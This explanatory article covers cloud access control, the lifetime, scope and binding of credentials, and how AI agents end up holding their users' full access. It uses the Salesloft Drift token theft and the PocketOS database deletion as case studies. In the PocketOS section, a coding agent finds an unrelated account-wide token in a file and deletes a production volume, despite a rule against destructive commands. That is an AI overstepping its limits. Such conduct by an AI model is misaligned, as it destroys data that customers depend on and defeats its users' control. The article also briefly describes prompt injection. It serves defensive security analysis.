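# Non-expiring tokens and the identity of AI agents in cloud access control

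## How a cloud decides whether to allow a request

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of a cloud platform that establishes who is making a request and decides what they may do. Every request to start a server, read a stored file or delete a database first passes through IAM. Providers designed these systems for people and conventional software, but AI agents now use them too. In an AI agent, a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal given in words. It has quickly become common for people to give an agent their own personal or company credentials, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agent can then do whatever its user can do for as long as the credentials work, and the cloud may be unable to distinguish the agent from the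 user.

The access check is older than AI agents, and it is easiest to follow with a person at the keyboard. Suppose that a developer named Mary rents a disk from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, and no longer wants it. AWS's term for such a disk is a volume. Mary opens a terminal and types one line, which AWS's *Use DeleteVolume with a CLI* gives as its example:

```
aws ec2 delete-volume --volume-id vol-049df61146c4d7901
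```

The command names a service (EC2, which rents out virtual machines and their disks), an operation and one volume. It prints nothing if it succeeds. A version for PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, prompts for confirmation first, but the caller can turn the prompt off.

The command-line program turns Mary's line into a web request. AWS's *DeleteVolume* lists two parameters specific to the operation: the ID of the volume and an optional "dry run" setting. In a dry run, AWS deletes nothing and only reports whether the caller has the required permission. Neither parameter lets Mary give a reason for the deletion, so the request will look the same whether she is clearing out old test data or making a bad mistake.

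### Authentication

Before AWS acts on the volume, it must establish which principal is making the request (authentication) and decide whether that principal may do what it asks (authorisation). A principal is whatever IAM recognises as the maker of a request, in this case Mary's user account. A credential is the secret or proof a caller uses to show that it is, or acts for, a principal. When Mary signs in to the AWS website, her credential is a password, perhaps with a second factor such as a code from her phone. Her command-line program instead uses an access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret and is commonly stored in a file on her machine.

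The program derives a signing key from the secret, which it never sends. The key is good for one service in one region on one day, and the program uses it to compute a signature over the details of the request. AWS repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the signatures differ. Most requests must also arrive within five minutes of their time stamp. Somebody who intercepted Mary's request therefore could not swap in another volume's ID or resend the request the next day.

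Many other services use a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who presents it. Here the caller does send the credential itself, usually as a long string of characters, and the service accepts it much as a cloakroom accepts a ticket. A signature gives better protection on the network. It gives none against copying at the source, because any person or program that can read Mary's access key can compute valid signatures with it. NIST makes the corresponding point about bearer tokens and fixed API keys, which do not prove identity, since whoever has access to them can make the call. What AWS learns from a correct signature is that somebody or something with the use of Mary's secret sent the request. IAM then treats the request as Mary's. (Some credentials stop working after a set time and others do not, which matters a good deal once a copy is in other hands.)

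A principal can be a program as well as a person. In AWS, a user or program can temporarily take on a role, which is an identity with its own permissions. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* describes a role as an identity that provides temporary credentials, useful for applications on rented machines and for access from one account to another. Google Cloud has service accounts for a similar purpose. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* defines a service account as a special kind of account that an application or computing workload typically uses, rather than a person. An email address identifies the account, and an application that authenticates as the account can access everything the account can.

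AWS and Google Cloud use the word "role" for different things. In Google Cloud, a role is a set of permissions that an administrator grants to a principal. An AWS role, unlike a Google Cloud role, can itself be the principal that makes a request.

### Authorisation

Once IAM has a principal, it gathers information about the request into a "request context". AWS's *How IAM works* lists the contents as the operation, the resource, the principal with its policies, data about the environment (the network address, the client program, the time) and data about the resource, such as its labels. IAM then looks for the policies that apply. A policy is a document that sets out permissions, each of which allows one operation on a resource.

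Mary's administrator has attached the following policy to her user account. It is an example from AWS's *How do I use IAM policy tags*, cut down to deletion only and without the punctuation of JSON, the data format in which AWS stores it:

```
Effect:     Allow
Action:     ec2:DeleteVolume
Resource:   arn:aws:ec2:*:111122223333:volume/*
Condition:  aws:ResourceTag/Owner equals "Mary"
```

The first line makes this an allow rule; the other possible value is Deny. The second names the operation, DeleteVolume in the EC2 service. The third gives the resources in AWS's standard notation. The long number is the customer's account, and the asterisks stand for any region and any volume, so this line alone would cover every disk in the account. The last line narrows that with a condition, which tests values in the request context. Here, the volume must have a label, or tag, with the key "Owner" and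 the value "Mary".

IAM compares the name in the last line with a label on the disk, not with the caller's identity. The policy applies to Mary because the administrator attached it to her account, so it needs no line identifying her as the caller. If the administrator attached the same policy to Bob's account, Bob could delete Mary's volumes.

IAM denies every request unless a policy allows it. If the volume in Mary's command has her tag, the four lines match and IAM allows the deletion. It would refuse to delete a volume with Bob's tag because nothing matches, even though no rule forbids the deletion. The four lines cover only deletion, so with them alone Mary could not even list her volumes. Her administrator has therefore added a separate statement that allows viewing operations, as AWS does in its fuller examples. An explicit deny overrides any allow. If the administrator added a rule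 against deleting volumes tagged "production", Mary could not delete a production volume even if it also had her tag. Several other kinds of policy, some of which cover a whole organisation, can further restrict what is allowed. The main exception to the default denial is the root user, the login that came with the account itself, whose requests AWS generally allows for resources in that account.

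Google Cloud makes this decision differently, using an "allow policy" attached to the resource. The policy contains role bindings, each of which links a role to the principals who hold it. When an authenticated principal tries to use the resource, Google Cloud checks the policy for a binding that gives the principal the required permission. In both systems, the decision depends on which principal the request comes from.

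A credential can also carry limits of its own. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a person authorize an application to act at a service without giving it her password. The service issues the application a token with one or more OAuth scopes, which are labels for the kinds of operation the token may be used for. If a calendar application's token has only a scope for reading appointments, the service refuses a request to send an email with it, even though the person could send the email herself. Scopes normally only restrict access, so a token with a scope for deleting files does not let its holder delete files that the person behind it may not delete. NIST describes the scopes in traditional tokens as static and coarse-grained, and contrasts them with API keys, which give broad access with no scopes. Mary's access key has no scopes either, so the policies that apply to Mary determine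 what a request signed with it may do.

### The log

AWS approves Mary's request and begins the deletion, which can take several minutes. CloudTrail, the AWS service that records calls, also writes an entry if it was already running. AWS's *How do I use CloudTrail to search for actions* includes a complete entry for the deletion of a volume. Somebody with the session name "jdoe" took on a role called Admin late in the evening of 14 February 2019 and deleted the volume about 53 minutes later. The entry gives the role, the session name, the identifier of the temporary access key, the time to the second, the network address, the ID of the volume, and a description supplied by the client program, which identifies it as AWS's command-line tool running on a Mac. It also shows that the person had not used a second factor.

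Most of the detail about the caller comes from the credential. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the relevant part of the entry contains the type of identity that made the request and the credentials it used. Where several people share a role, an administrator can require each of them to state a "source identity" when they assume it. CloudTrail then records that name with their later calls, which helps an investigator trace those calls to a person. The printed entry has no field for what the person was trying to do, and AWS could hardly have filled one in, because the request did not contain that information.

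### What an AI agent does

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, uses "agent" only for AI systems that take actions based on decisions made while the model is running. This definition excludes chatbots that only produce text.

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The program sends the model a text containing the user's instruction and a description of the available tools, such as one for running commands in a terminal. If the model's reply contains a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs, the program carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The model generates its next reply from the updated text. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, or when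 the program or the user stops it.

The model only produces text. The surrounding program runs the command, with whatever credentials the command finds on the machine. But the choice of command depends on how the model interprets an instruction that may be loose. South contrasts this with the button clicks and forms of older software, which leave a clear, auditable record of what the user agreed to. An agent may get a forwarded email thread and a sentence of instruction, and has to work out from these how far its authority extends.

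The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A developer puts an MCP server in front of a service, and the server offers functions for the model to call and read-only material, such as files. According to South, the first design of the protocol had no authentication. Its developers have since settled on OAuth 2.1 for the connection between agent and server, but in late 2025 the server's own login to the service behind it still often relied on custom code.

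Prompt injection is text that somebody puts where an agent will read it, to make the agent act for someone other than its user. It can work because the model receives both the user's instruction and the contents of a web page, an email or a label on a disk as text, and may follow a command in those contents as if it came from the user.

### The same command from an agent

Mary now starts an agent in her terminal and asks it to remove the unused test disks. The agent runs a command that lists the volumes. The model wrongly identifies another of Mary's volumes as an unused test disk and replies with a tool call containing the command Mary typed earlier, but with this volume's ID. The agent's program runs the command. AWS's command-line tool finds Mary's access key in its usual file and signs the request. AWS verifies the signature and identifies the principal as Mary. The volume has her tag,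 so the policy allows the deletion. The command prints nothing, which the model treats as success, and it moves on to the next disk.

CloudTrail records a deletion by Mary, made with her key from her network address through the standard command-line tool. Every step of the check was the same as when she typed the command herself. Vendors are building systems that register agents as separate principals, but Mary's agent does not use one. NIST describes her arrangement, in which an agent runs locally with its user's credentials, as a common way to deploy agents.

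The second deletion raises three questions. How long does the agent's access last, given that the key in the file may keep working after the disks are gone? Whose access is it, if Mary holds the permissions but a program she started is using them? And did Mary want this disk deleted, given that IAM could check only a request in her name and a tag against its rules?

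## Tokens that do not expire

Mary's access key will still work next year unless somebody deactivates or deletes it. AWS counts access keys among the long-term credentials that "do not expire". A long-lived token has no expiry date, or stays valid for months unless somebody revokes it. Mary's key is strictly a signing secret, not a token, but the question of lifetime is the same for both.

People often confuse a token's lifetime with its scope and binding. Lifetime is how long the token works. Scope is the set of operations and resources for which a service accepts it. Binding, which bearer tokens lack, restricts use of the token to callers that can also prove they hold a particular cryptographic key.

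A token's lifetime, its permissions and how hard it is to steal vary independently. A token that expires in an hour may allow its holder to delete every disk in an account, while a token that never expires may only allow its holder to read one calendar. A key that never expires can also be very hard to steal. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* describes how a customer can generate a key pair inside a hardware security module, a device that computes signatures without revealing the private key, and upload only the public key. Google Cloud says such a key might not need regular replacement. The module stops a thief from taking the key, but it does not restrain the program that is supposed to use it, because a program on the right machine can still request signatures.

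### Default lifetimes

AWS access keys have no expiry date, and Google Cloud service account keys have none unless an administrator sets one. According to Google Cloud's *Create and delete service account keys*, the customer downloads a key as a small file containing the private key and the account's email address, and can move or rename the file freely. An administrator can set a lifetime in hours for new keys, but it does not apply to existing ones. A thief may prefer such a file to a password, because service accounts face no additional sign-in checks, while a stolen password will probably fail if the account also requires a second factor.

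A personal access token is a string that a user creates in a service's settings and gives to a script in place of a password. The user normally chooses the token's lifetime when creating it. GitHub, the code-hosting service, lets users choose no expiry date, although an organisation can forbid such tokens from accessing its own code.

OAuth uses two kinds of token. The application sends a short-lived access token with each request. When that token expires, the application uses a refresh token to get a new access token without the user signing in again. Under AWS's *Sign-In with OAuth 2.0*, access tokens last up to an hour, and each refresh token works once and is then replaced. Refresh tokens have no common default lifetime. Ping Identity, which sells sign-in systems, ties them to a session that expires 30 days after the user's last sign-on. Some services issue refresh tokens that last until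 somebody revokes them.

### Why people keep them

A backup job that runs at three in the morning has nobody to type a password or read a code from a phone. The easy solution is to create a key, put it in the job's configuration and leave it there. If the key expired, the backups would stop. Google Cloud advises against expiry dates on keys for production systems and for the pipelines that build and install software, because an expired key could cause an outage. It recommends that customers instead replace keys on a schedule (rotation). But whoever rotates a key has to find every program that uses the old one, and any program they miss will fail. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that teams leave even leaked secrets in place because they fear outages.

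Long-lived keys are also used because they are convenient. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure Foundry, a service for running AI models, creates them with each new resource by default, and that 97% of organisations using Azure keep this default. Popular guides to setting up MCP servers often tell readers to put an API key directly in a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub pages and confirmed that 2,117 were valid.

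GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, and Datadog sells cloud monitoring and security, so both companies have a commercial interest in the problem they measure. Their figures are still the most detailed available on how common old credentials are.

GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) during 2025, 34% more than in the previous year. Public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. The count covers secrets of every kind, including those that expire. GitGuardian's retests of secrets it had found and confirmed as valid in 2022 give better evidence about expiry. Nearly 70% were still valid in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. Of the secrets found in 2025, 77% were still valid, which suggests that owners who do not replace a leaked secret fairly soon tend not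 to replace it at all. The retests cover only secrets that GitGuardian can check, so they miss many passwords and private keys.

Datadog looked at the age of keys in use, leaked or not, in a sample of thousands of its customers. It considered only accounts with at least one active key and took the oldest key of each. Datadog (2024) and Datadog (2025) reported the share of keys more than a year old, and the 2026 edition, with data from September of that year, gives the share more than three years old:

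| Type of account | Over 1 year, 2024 | Over 1 year, 2025 | Over 3 years, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS users | 60% | 59% | 30% |
| Google Cloud service accounts | 62% | 55% | 29% |
| Microsoft Entra ID applications | 46% | 40% | about 13% |

In 2023, 20% of the AWS users and about 17% of the Google Cloud service accounts had a key more than three years old. Keys that old have since become more common on both platforms, even though the providers advise against them. Datadog's customers are not a random sample of cloud users. An old key has not necessarily leaked, but its owner has had years to copy it and forget where the copies are.

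### Temporary credentials and federation

A cloud's token service exchanges proof of identity for credentials that stop working by themselves. In AWS, Mary's program can ask the service for a role. AWS checks that she may take on the role and returns a new key identifier, a new secret and a session token, which AWS uses to indicate when the set expires. The program signs its requests as before and attaches the session token. The credentials last an hour by default and at least 15 minutes, according to AWS, and an administrator can set the upper limit for a role at AWS anywhere from one hour to twelve. After that, AWS rejects them. The program can request a new set for as long as Mary still has permission to use the role. (The expiry time is not quite absolute: if a fault on its side prevents renewal, AWS may extend the old credentials.)

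Mary's program still needs some credential for its first request. If that is her access key, the program still depends on a long-lived secret. A cloud provider can solve this on machines it rents out, since it runs them and can identify which one sent the request. An administrator attaches a role or service account to the machine, and programs there get temporary credentials from the platform.

Workload identity federation extends this to programs that run elsewhere. Suppose that Mary's company keeps its code on GitHub, and that GitHub runs a job to install each new version on AWS:

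1. An administrator registers GitHub with AWS as a trusted identity provider, and writes a rule that jobs from the company's code repository may take on a role called Deploy.
2. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement naming the repository. The statement follows OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth.
3. The job sends the statement to AWS's token service.
4. AWS verifies GitHub's signature, compares the repository with the rule and returns temporary credentials for Deploy.

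Nobody has to log in, and the company stores no AWS secret at GitHub. If the system running the backup job can issue such statements, this removes the main excuse for the job's permanent key. Google Cloud tells customers to create a service account key only when neither an attached account nor federation will work. Among organisations using GitHub's job system, Datadog found that 54% of those on AWS relied on federation alone in 2026, up from 37% in 2024. The figure was 22% on Google Cloud and 5% on Azure.

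Federation does not protect a job from malicious code running inside it, because any program in the job can use its credentials. Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spread through shared software packages, targeted both stored keys and the short-lived credentials that cloud machines get from their platform. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 machines hit by the second wave and found that 59% were build machines, not personal computers.

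### Binding a token to its holder

Anyone who copies a temporary bearer token can use it until it expires, whereas using a sender-constrained token also requires a private key. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is one standard for sender-constrained tokens.

The application first generates a private and a public key. When it asks for a token, it includes the public key and a short signed message, called a proof. The login server issues a token tied to that public key. For each later request, the application signs a fresh proof and sends it with the token, and the service checks the signature against the public key. In AWS's code, the proof contains a unique identifier, the current time and the address of the service. Somebody who finds the token in a log cannot produce a valid proof, and an old proof copied from the network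 soon becomes useless. The standard can bind access tokens, and also refresh tokens for applications that have no secret of their own to authenticate with. The IETF text describes programs installed on a user's device as good candidates because they often have protected storage for keys.

Mutual TLS gets a similar result one layer down. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one too and proves that it holds the matching private key. The login server records a fingerprint of the client's certificate with the token, and the service accepts the token only over a connection made with that certificate. An organisation has to issue and renew certificates for all its clients, so mutual TLS suits servers better than phone apps.

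Both methods depend on where the private key is stored. If it is in an ordinary file next to the token, a thief who copies the folder gets both. Mary's access key is stored in an ordinary file, so it already has this weakness.

### What an expiry date limits

A shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen token. If the theft is equally likely at any moment before the token expires, the token has half its lifetime left on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day token. A token with no expiry date works until somebody revokes it. This may happen quickly for a key found on a public page, because Google Cloud has disabled exposed service account keys by default since June 2024. GitGuardian's retests indicate that many other secrets stay valid for years.

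The assumption of a random moment can be wrong in either direction. Malware on Mary's machine could copy each token as it arrives, use it for the whole hour and then take the next one. But a thief might need days or weeks to find a token left in a log or an old backup, as Google Cloud points out. If the search takes 14 days, a one-hour token will always have expired by then. A 90-day token gives the thief an average of (90 − 14)² / (2 × 90), or about 32 days, counting already expired tokens as zero. The search does not reduce the time left on a token that has no expiry date.

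Expiry also ends access that people have forgotten. If Mary gives an agent a one-day credential for the disks and forgets about it, the agent cannot use the credential next month, even if it is still running. This protects her from thieves and from some of the agent's later mistakes.

It does almost nothing about misuse while the token is valid. An AI agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. The table shows how many deletions of that length would fit, one after another, into different lifetimes:

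| Lifetime | Average time left to a thief | Nine-second deletions in a full lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 100 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 400 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 4,800 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 864,000 |
| No expiry | until revocation | no limit |

Mary also cannot solve this by shortening the token's lifetime further. Her agent needs a working credential for at least as long as the clean-up takes, which is enough time to delete the wrong disk. Binding the token to its holder does not help either, because the agent is the holder. Only a narrower token scope or a narrower policy could have stopped the request.

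### Automatic renewal

A short-lived token is arguably long-lived in effect if a program keeps renewing it from a standing login. AWS's replacement for access keys on developers' machines renews credentials this way, but only for a limited time. Mary runs `aws login` in the morning and signs in through her browser. According to AWS's *Login credentials provider*, the credentials she receives expire after 15 minutes, but AWS's tools renew them automatically for up to 12 hours. By default, the tools store the refresh token and the credentials together in a folder on her machine. When the session ends, she has to log in again.

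The objection is correct for the agent. If Mary starts it at nine in the morning, it can keep deleting disks until nine in the evening, using 48 sets of credentials in succession, without needing her to approve any of the renewals. The lifetime that matters for the agent is how long it can run before it needs her again, which here is 12 hours.

How long a thief has access depends on what was stolen. Credentials copied from a log work for 15 minutes at most. A refresh token could extend access for the rest of the day, but AWS's *login_credentials.rb*, the part of its Ruby toolkit that handles this login, attaches a DPoP proof to the renewal request, so the thief would also need the private key. Single-use refresh tokens, such as those in AWS's OAuth service, may also alert the owner to the theft, because the owner's copy stops working if the thief uses the token first.

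Because its credentials must be renewed, Mary's login also ends that evening if nobody does anything, whereas a forgotten access key keeps working. An administrator can end the login sooner by withdrawing the permission to renew, and the last credentials will then expire within 15 minutes.

The 12-hour limit is the main answer to the objection, which succeeds completely without such a limit. AWS also lets an agent with AWS credentials exchange them for a short-lived OAuth token without a browser, and repeat the exchange when the token expires. If the agent does this with Mary's access key, it can keep getting tokens for as long as the key exists, and so can anyone who copies the key. The short lifetime protects only against the loss of the OAuth token itself. Google Cloud blocks a program from using a service account's short-lived token to get the next token for the same account. This would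 be more dangerous, because a thief could renew a stolen token indefinitely.

### The theft of the Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, a thief used tokens that companies had issued to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft that companies use to communicate with visitors to their websites. Many customers had connected Drift through OAuth to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records, so Drift's systems held tokens for their Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the thief obtained both OAuth tokens and refresh tokens, and that Google's investigators knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

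*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the investigation by Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant. The thief used the tokens from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. They counted the customers' accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, exported large amounts of data, and then deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived. The investigators found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform, which accepted the tokens because they were valid. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

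Twelve days passed between the first known use of the stolen tokens and their revocation. A one-hour access token that could not be renewed would have expired long before then. Larsen and colleagues do not give the lifetimes of the stolen tokens, so we cannot tell how much of the access came from renewal. They advise customers to set session timeouts that limit how long a compromised session lasts.

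Binding the tokens to Drift might have helped more. The IP addresses that investigators linked to the campaign include exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so tokens issued to Drift evidently worked for someone else. If they had been sender-constrained, the thief would also have needed Drift's private keys, though an intruder who could reach the stored tokens might have found those too.

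Token scope did limit the thief's access in one part of the case. On 9 August the thief used tokens from a separate Drift integration to read email in what Larsen and colleagues call a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens could open only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts in the same company.

The thief, not the chat agent, chose these actions, so the case is evidence about stolen tokens rather than about agents that misread their instructions. Investigators believed the thief mainly wanted more credentials and searched the exported records for passwords, tokens for the data platform Snowflake, and AWS access keys, whose identifiers begin with AKIA. Revoking Drift's tokens on 20 August did not disable those keys. Any key that a customer had pasted into a support case would keep working until its owner found and revoked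 it.

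## How an agent comes to hold its user's full access

When Mary starts an agent on her own machine, it can use the credentials that are already there. She does not have to hand them over, and no one has to steal them, as someone had to steal the Drift tokens.

When Mary types the agent's name in her terminal, her operating system starts it as a process (a running program) under her local user account. The operating system controls which files a process may open largely based on the account it runs under, so the agent can open almost any file that Mary can, including the one with her AWS access key.

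The agent also receives Mary's environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the processes it starts. Developers often store tokens in them to keep the tokens out of their code. If Mary's terminal has a variable containing a token, the agent gets a copy, and so does every command the agent runs. Login sessions, such as the one `aws login` opens, are a third source of access. An agent that controls her browser can also use the websites where she is signed in.

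The agent does not have to look for a credential, because the cloud's command-line tool does that. A typical example is the tool from Railway, a cloud platform where many small companies run their applications and databases. Developers run `railway login` or, for automated jobs, set one of two environment variables. `RAILWAY_TOKEN` holds a token for one project, and `RAILWAY_API_TOKEN` holds a token for a whole account or for a workspace, which is a team's shared area. After that, `railway up` deploys code with no credential in the command. According to Railway's *Using the CLI*, an account token lets the tool perform every action on every project that the token's owner can access.

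The developer may not know which credential a command will use. According to a reply in the user forum thread *Railway CLI rejects newly created tokens for non-interactive CI auth*, the project token silently overrides the broader token if both variables are set. That order is safer than the reverse, but if somebody later removes the project token, the same command will presumably run with the broader one.

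The request then reaches the cloud in Mary's name. Nobody decided that the agent should have all her access. Her administrator gave her permissions that suited her job, Mary saved a key to avoid entering it each time, and the tool's developers made the tool find the key automatically. They all expected Mary to be the user. Installing the agent created no new permission, so there was nothing to approve. But when Mary connects a calendar application through OAuth, she sees a page that lists the permissions the application requests, and she can refuse.

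"Full access" slightly overstates what the agent can do in one respect and understates it in another. The agent cannot use a password that Mary has memorised or a code on her phone, so it cannot reach some services unless she has already signed in. But her machine may hold credentials for other principals, such as the service account key of a backup job that she once set up. If that service account has permission to delete storage that Mary's user account cannot, the agent can delete it.

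### Ambient authority

Ambient authority is authority that applies to every request a program makes, without the program choosing it for that request. Mary's deletion command relies on ambient authority because it names no credential. Her command-line tool would use the same key to list her disks or start a server, so a command that only needs to read runs with the authority to delete.

A program can instead hold several narrow credentials and present a specific one with each request. Suppose Mary's agent had one credential for listing volumes and another for deleting a single named test disk. When the model picked the wrong disk, the deletion would fail because neither credential allowed it.

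Ambient authority is much older than AI agents, and it is convenient because few people would want to select a key for every command. Mary's text editor can read her access key as easily as her agent can, but the editor has no code for deleting disks, and its behaviour changes only when she updates it or adds an extension. The agent's model composes commands as it runs, so the agent might run any command that her key allows.

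Mary could run the agent under a separate account on her machine, or in a container, which is a closed-off environment with its own files. The agent would then start with none of her credentials. Before it could do any cloud work, she would have to choose a credential to give it, a choice she doesn't have to make when the agent inherits hers.

### How common the practice is

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) provides the most direct figures. They come from an online survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry association, which received 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers, but Aembit gains if companies conclude that they manage agents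 badly.

The survey asked how an organisation typically represents an agent's identity when the agent performs an action:

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174%, so many respondents chose more than one. The 31% is therefore the share of organisations in which some agents act as a human user, as Mary's does, not the share of agents that do so. Because an organisation with one such agent counts as much as an organisation with a thousand, the survey cannot support Baron's heading that "most" agents borrow an identity.

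Respondents were also asked what typically determines an agent's access: 23% said the permissions of the person making the request, 25% said predefined rules or automation logic, and 18% said the agent's own permissions. In addition, 52% said that agents sometimes or often inherit access originally meant for a person or another system, while 29% said this happens rarely or never. These answers fit the mechanism described above, though they also cover agents that inherit access from a service account.

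The most widely publicised figure is weaker than it looks. The headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) is based on the 68% of respondents who did not say they could distinguish the two "very clearly", including anyone who chose a more moderate answer. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it.

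The survey may also miss many agents that inherit a user's access, because a security manager knows about the agents the company has formally deployed, but perhaps not about the one a developer installed last week and started in a terminal full of credentials. *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), from the identity vendor Strata Identity, presents a separate Alliance survey, which found that 44% of organisations rely on static API keys to authenticate agents. Strata has much the same commercial interest as Aembit, and the figure does not show how many of those keys belong to a person.

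### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted its production database, the live database its customers depended on, which was stored on a Railway volume. There are two detailed accounts of how this happened. Crane, the company's founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on 25 April, the day after the deletion, when the data was still missing and he had contacted lawyers. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, appeared on 28 April, after the data was recovered.

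The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. According to Crane, the agent decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.

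The agent then sent a single web request with the token attached. Both accounts print its content:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

In the query language that Railway's API uses, a mutation is a request that changes something. This one, like Mary's command, consisted of an operation and a volume ID. The API immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database, without requiring confirmation. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds, and Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request like one from the command-line tool or an automated job.

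Strictly speaking, ambient authority explains only the first half of this. The agent could read the unrelated file because it ran under a user account that could read it. The request to Railway did not rely on ambient authority, because the agent selected a particular bearer token and attached it. A developer who merely clears the environment variables before starting an agent therefore gains little if other tokens remain in readable files. (An expiry date might have helped here, since the token was left over from earlier work.)

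The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, apparently in full.

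Crane also asked the agent for an explanation and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether environments shared the volume. This is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model generates such an answer afterwards from the text of the session and the question, and the answer can be plausible without being accurate.

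The answer is more useful for the rule it quotes, which prohibited destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. (Git is a program that tracks changes to code.) Crane says this is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own rules for the project. The wording covers git commands but not calls to a cloud, although its purpose seems clear enough. The rule was only text in the model's input, and nothing enforced it. Railway did enforce the token's limits, but they were very wide.

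### Where the two accounts differ

Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the request and on the lack of a confirmation step. They disagree most about tokens. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", root being the traditional name for an account with unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered four levels of access:

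- An account token reaches everything its owner can reach, in every workspace.
- A workspace token reaches one workspace.
- A project token reaches one project and can be limited to one environment.
- OAuth gives an outside application the permissions that a user approves.

The token in the file was an account token, the broadest kind.

Crane was wrong about environments. In January 2026, Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens that worked in only one environment, and it warned that a token tied to a personal account would give access to all of its owner's resources.

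He was largely right about operations. According to Railway's guide to the command-line tool, a project token allows all project-level actions in its environment. On the company's forum, mariocodesforfun asked in *API Token Read Only Access* whether Railway offered read-only access, and the reply was that API tokens should inherit the user's access to the workspace. Another user later asked for a read-only token, for "a little more peace of mind" when using the tool with AI agents.

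Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed", but this is doubtful for a token needed only to manage domains. A project token for staging should have prevented the deletion if the volume belonged only to production. But if the domains belonged to production services, Crane would have needed a project token for production, which would probably have let the agent delete the production volume too. Neither man says which environment the domains were in. Both agree that the page for creating tokens was unclear, and Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token there gave it more access than the work required.

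They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed these had been deleted, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself and, according to its documentation, wiping a volume deleted them. Abdelwahab answers that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. The recovery shows that usable copies survived. On Saturday, though, Crane could not reach them, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway could not tell him whether a recovery was possible.

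Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane measured a different period. He had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply, so Cooper's 30 minutes must start from a later conversation. PocketOS was without its recent data from Friday afternoon until Sunday.

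### Railway's changes

Railway had already dealt with accidental deletions by people. In August 2025, *Changelog #0252* (2025) introduced a 48-hour grace period in which customers could restore a deleted volume with one click. The grace period applied to deletions from the dashboard but not through the API. After the PocketOS incident, *Changelog #0288* (2026) extended it to the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups.

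With this delay, Crane could have restored the volume himself as soon as he noticed the loss. The delay would not have prevented the agent from requesting the deletion, and somebody still has to discover the deletion within 48 hours. If an agent deleted a little-used volume on a Friday evening and nobody checked it over the weekend, the volume could be permanently lost by Sunday evening. A delay on deleting volumes also does not protect a database from an agent that logs in and deletes its records.

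Railway also promised to make clearer what each token can access, and it now advises developers to use "the narrowest token that does the job". The token table in Railway's *Public API* still divides tokens by workspace, project and environment, and it lists user-approved permissions only for OAuth.

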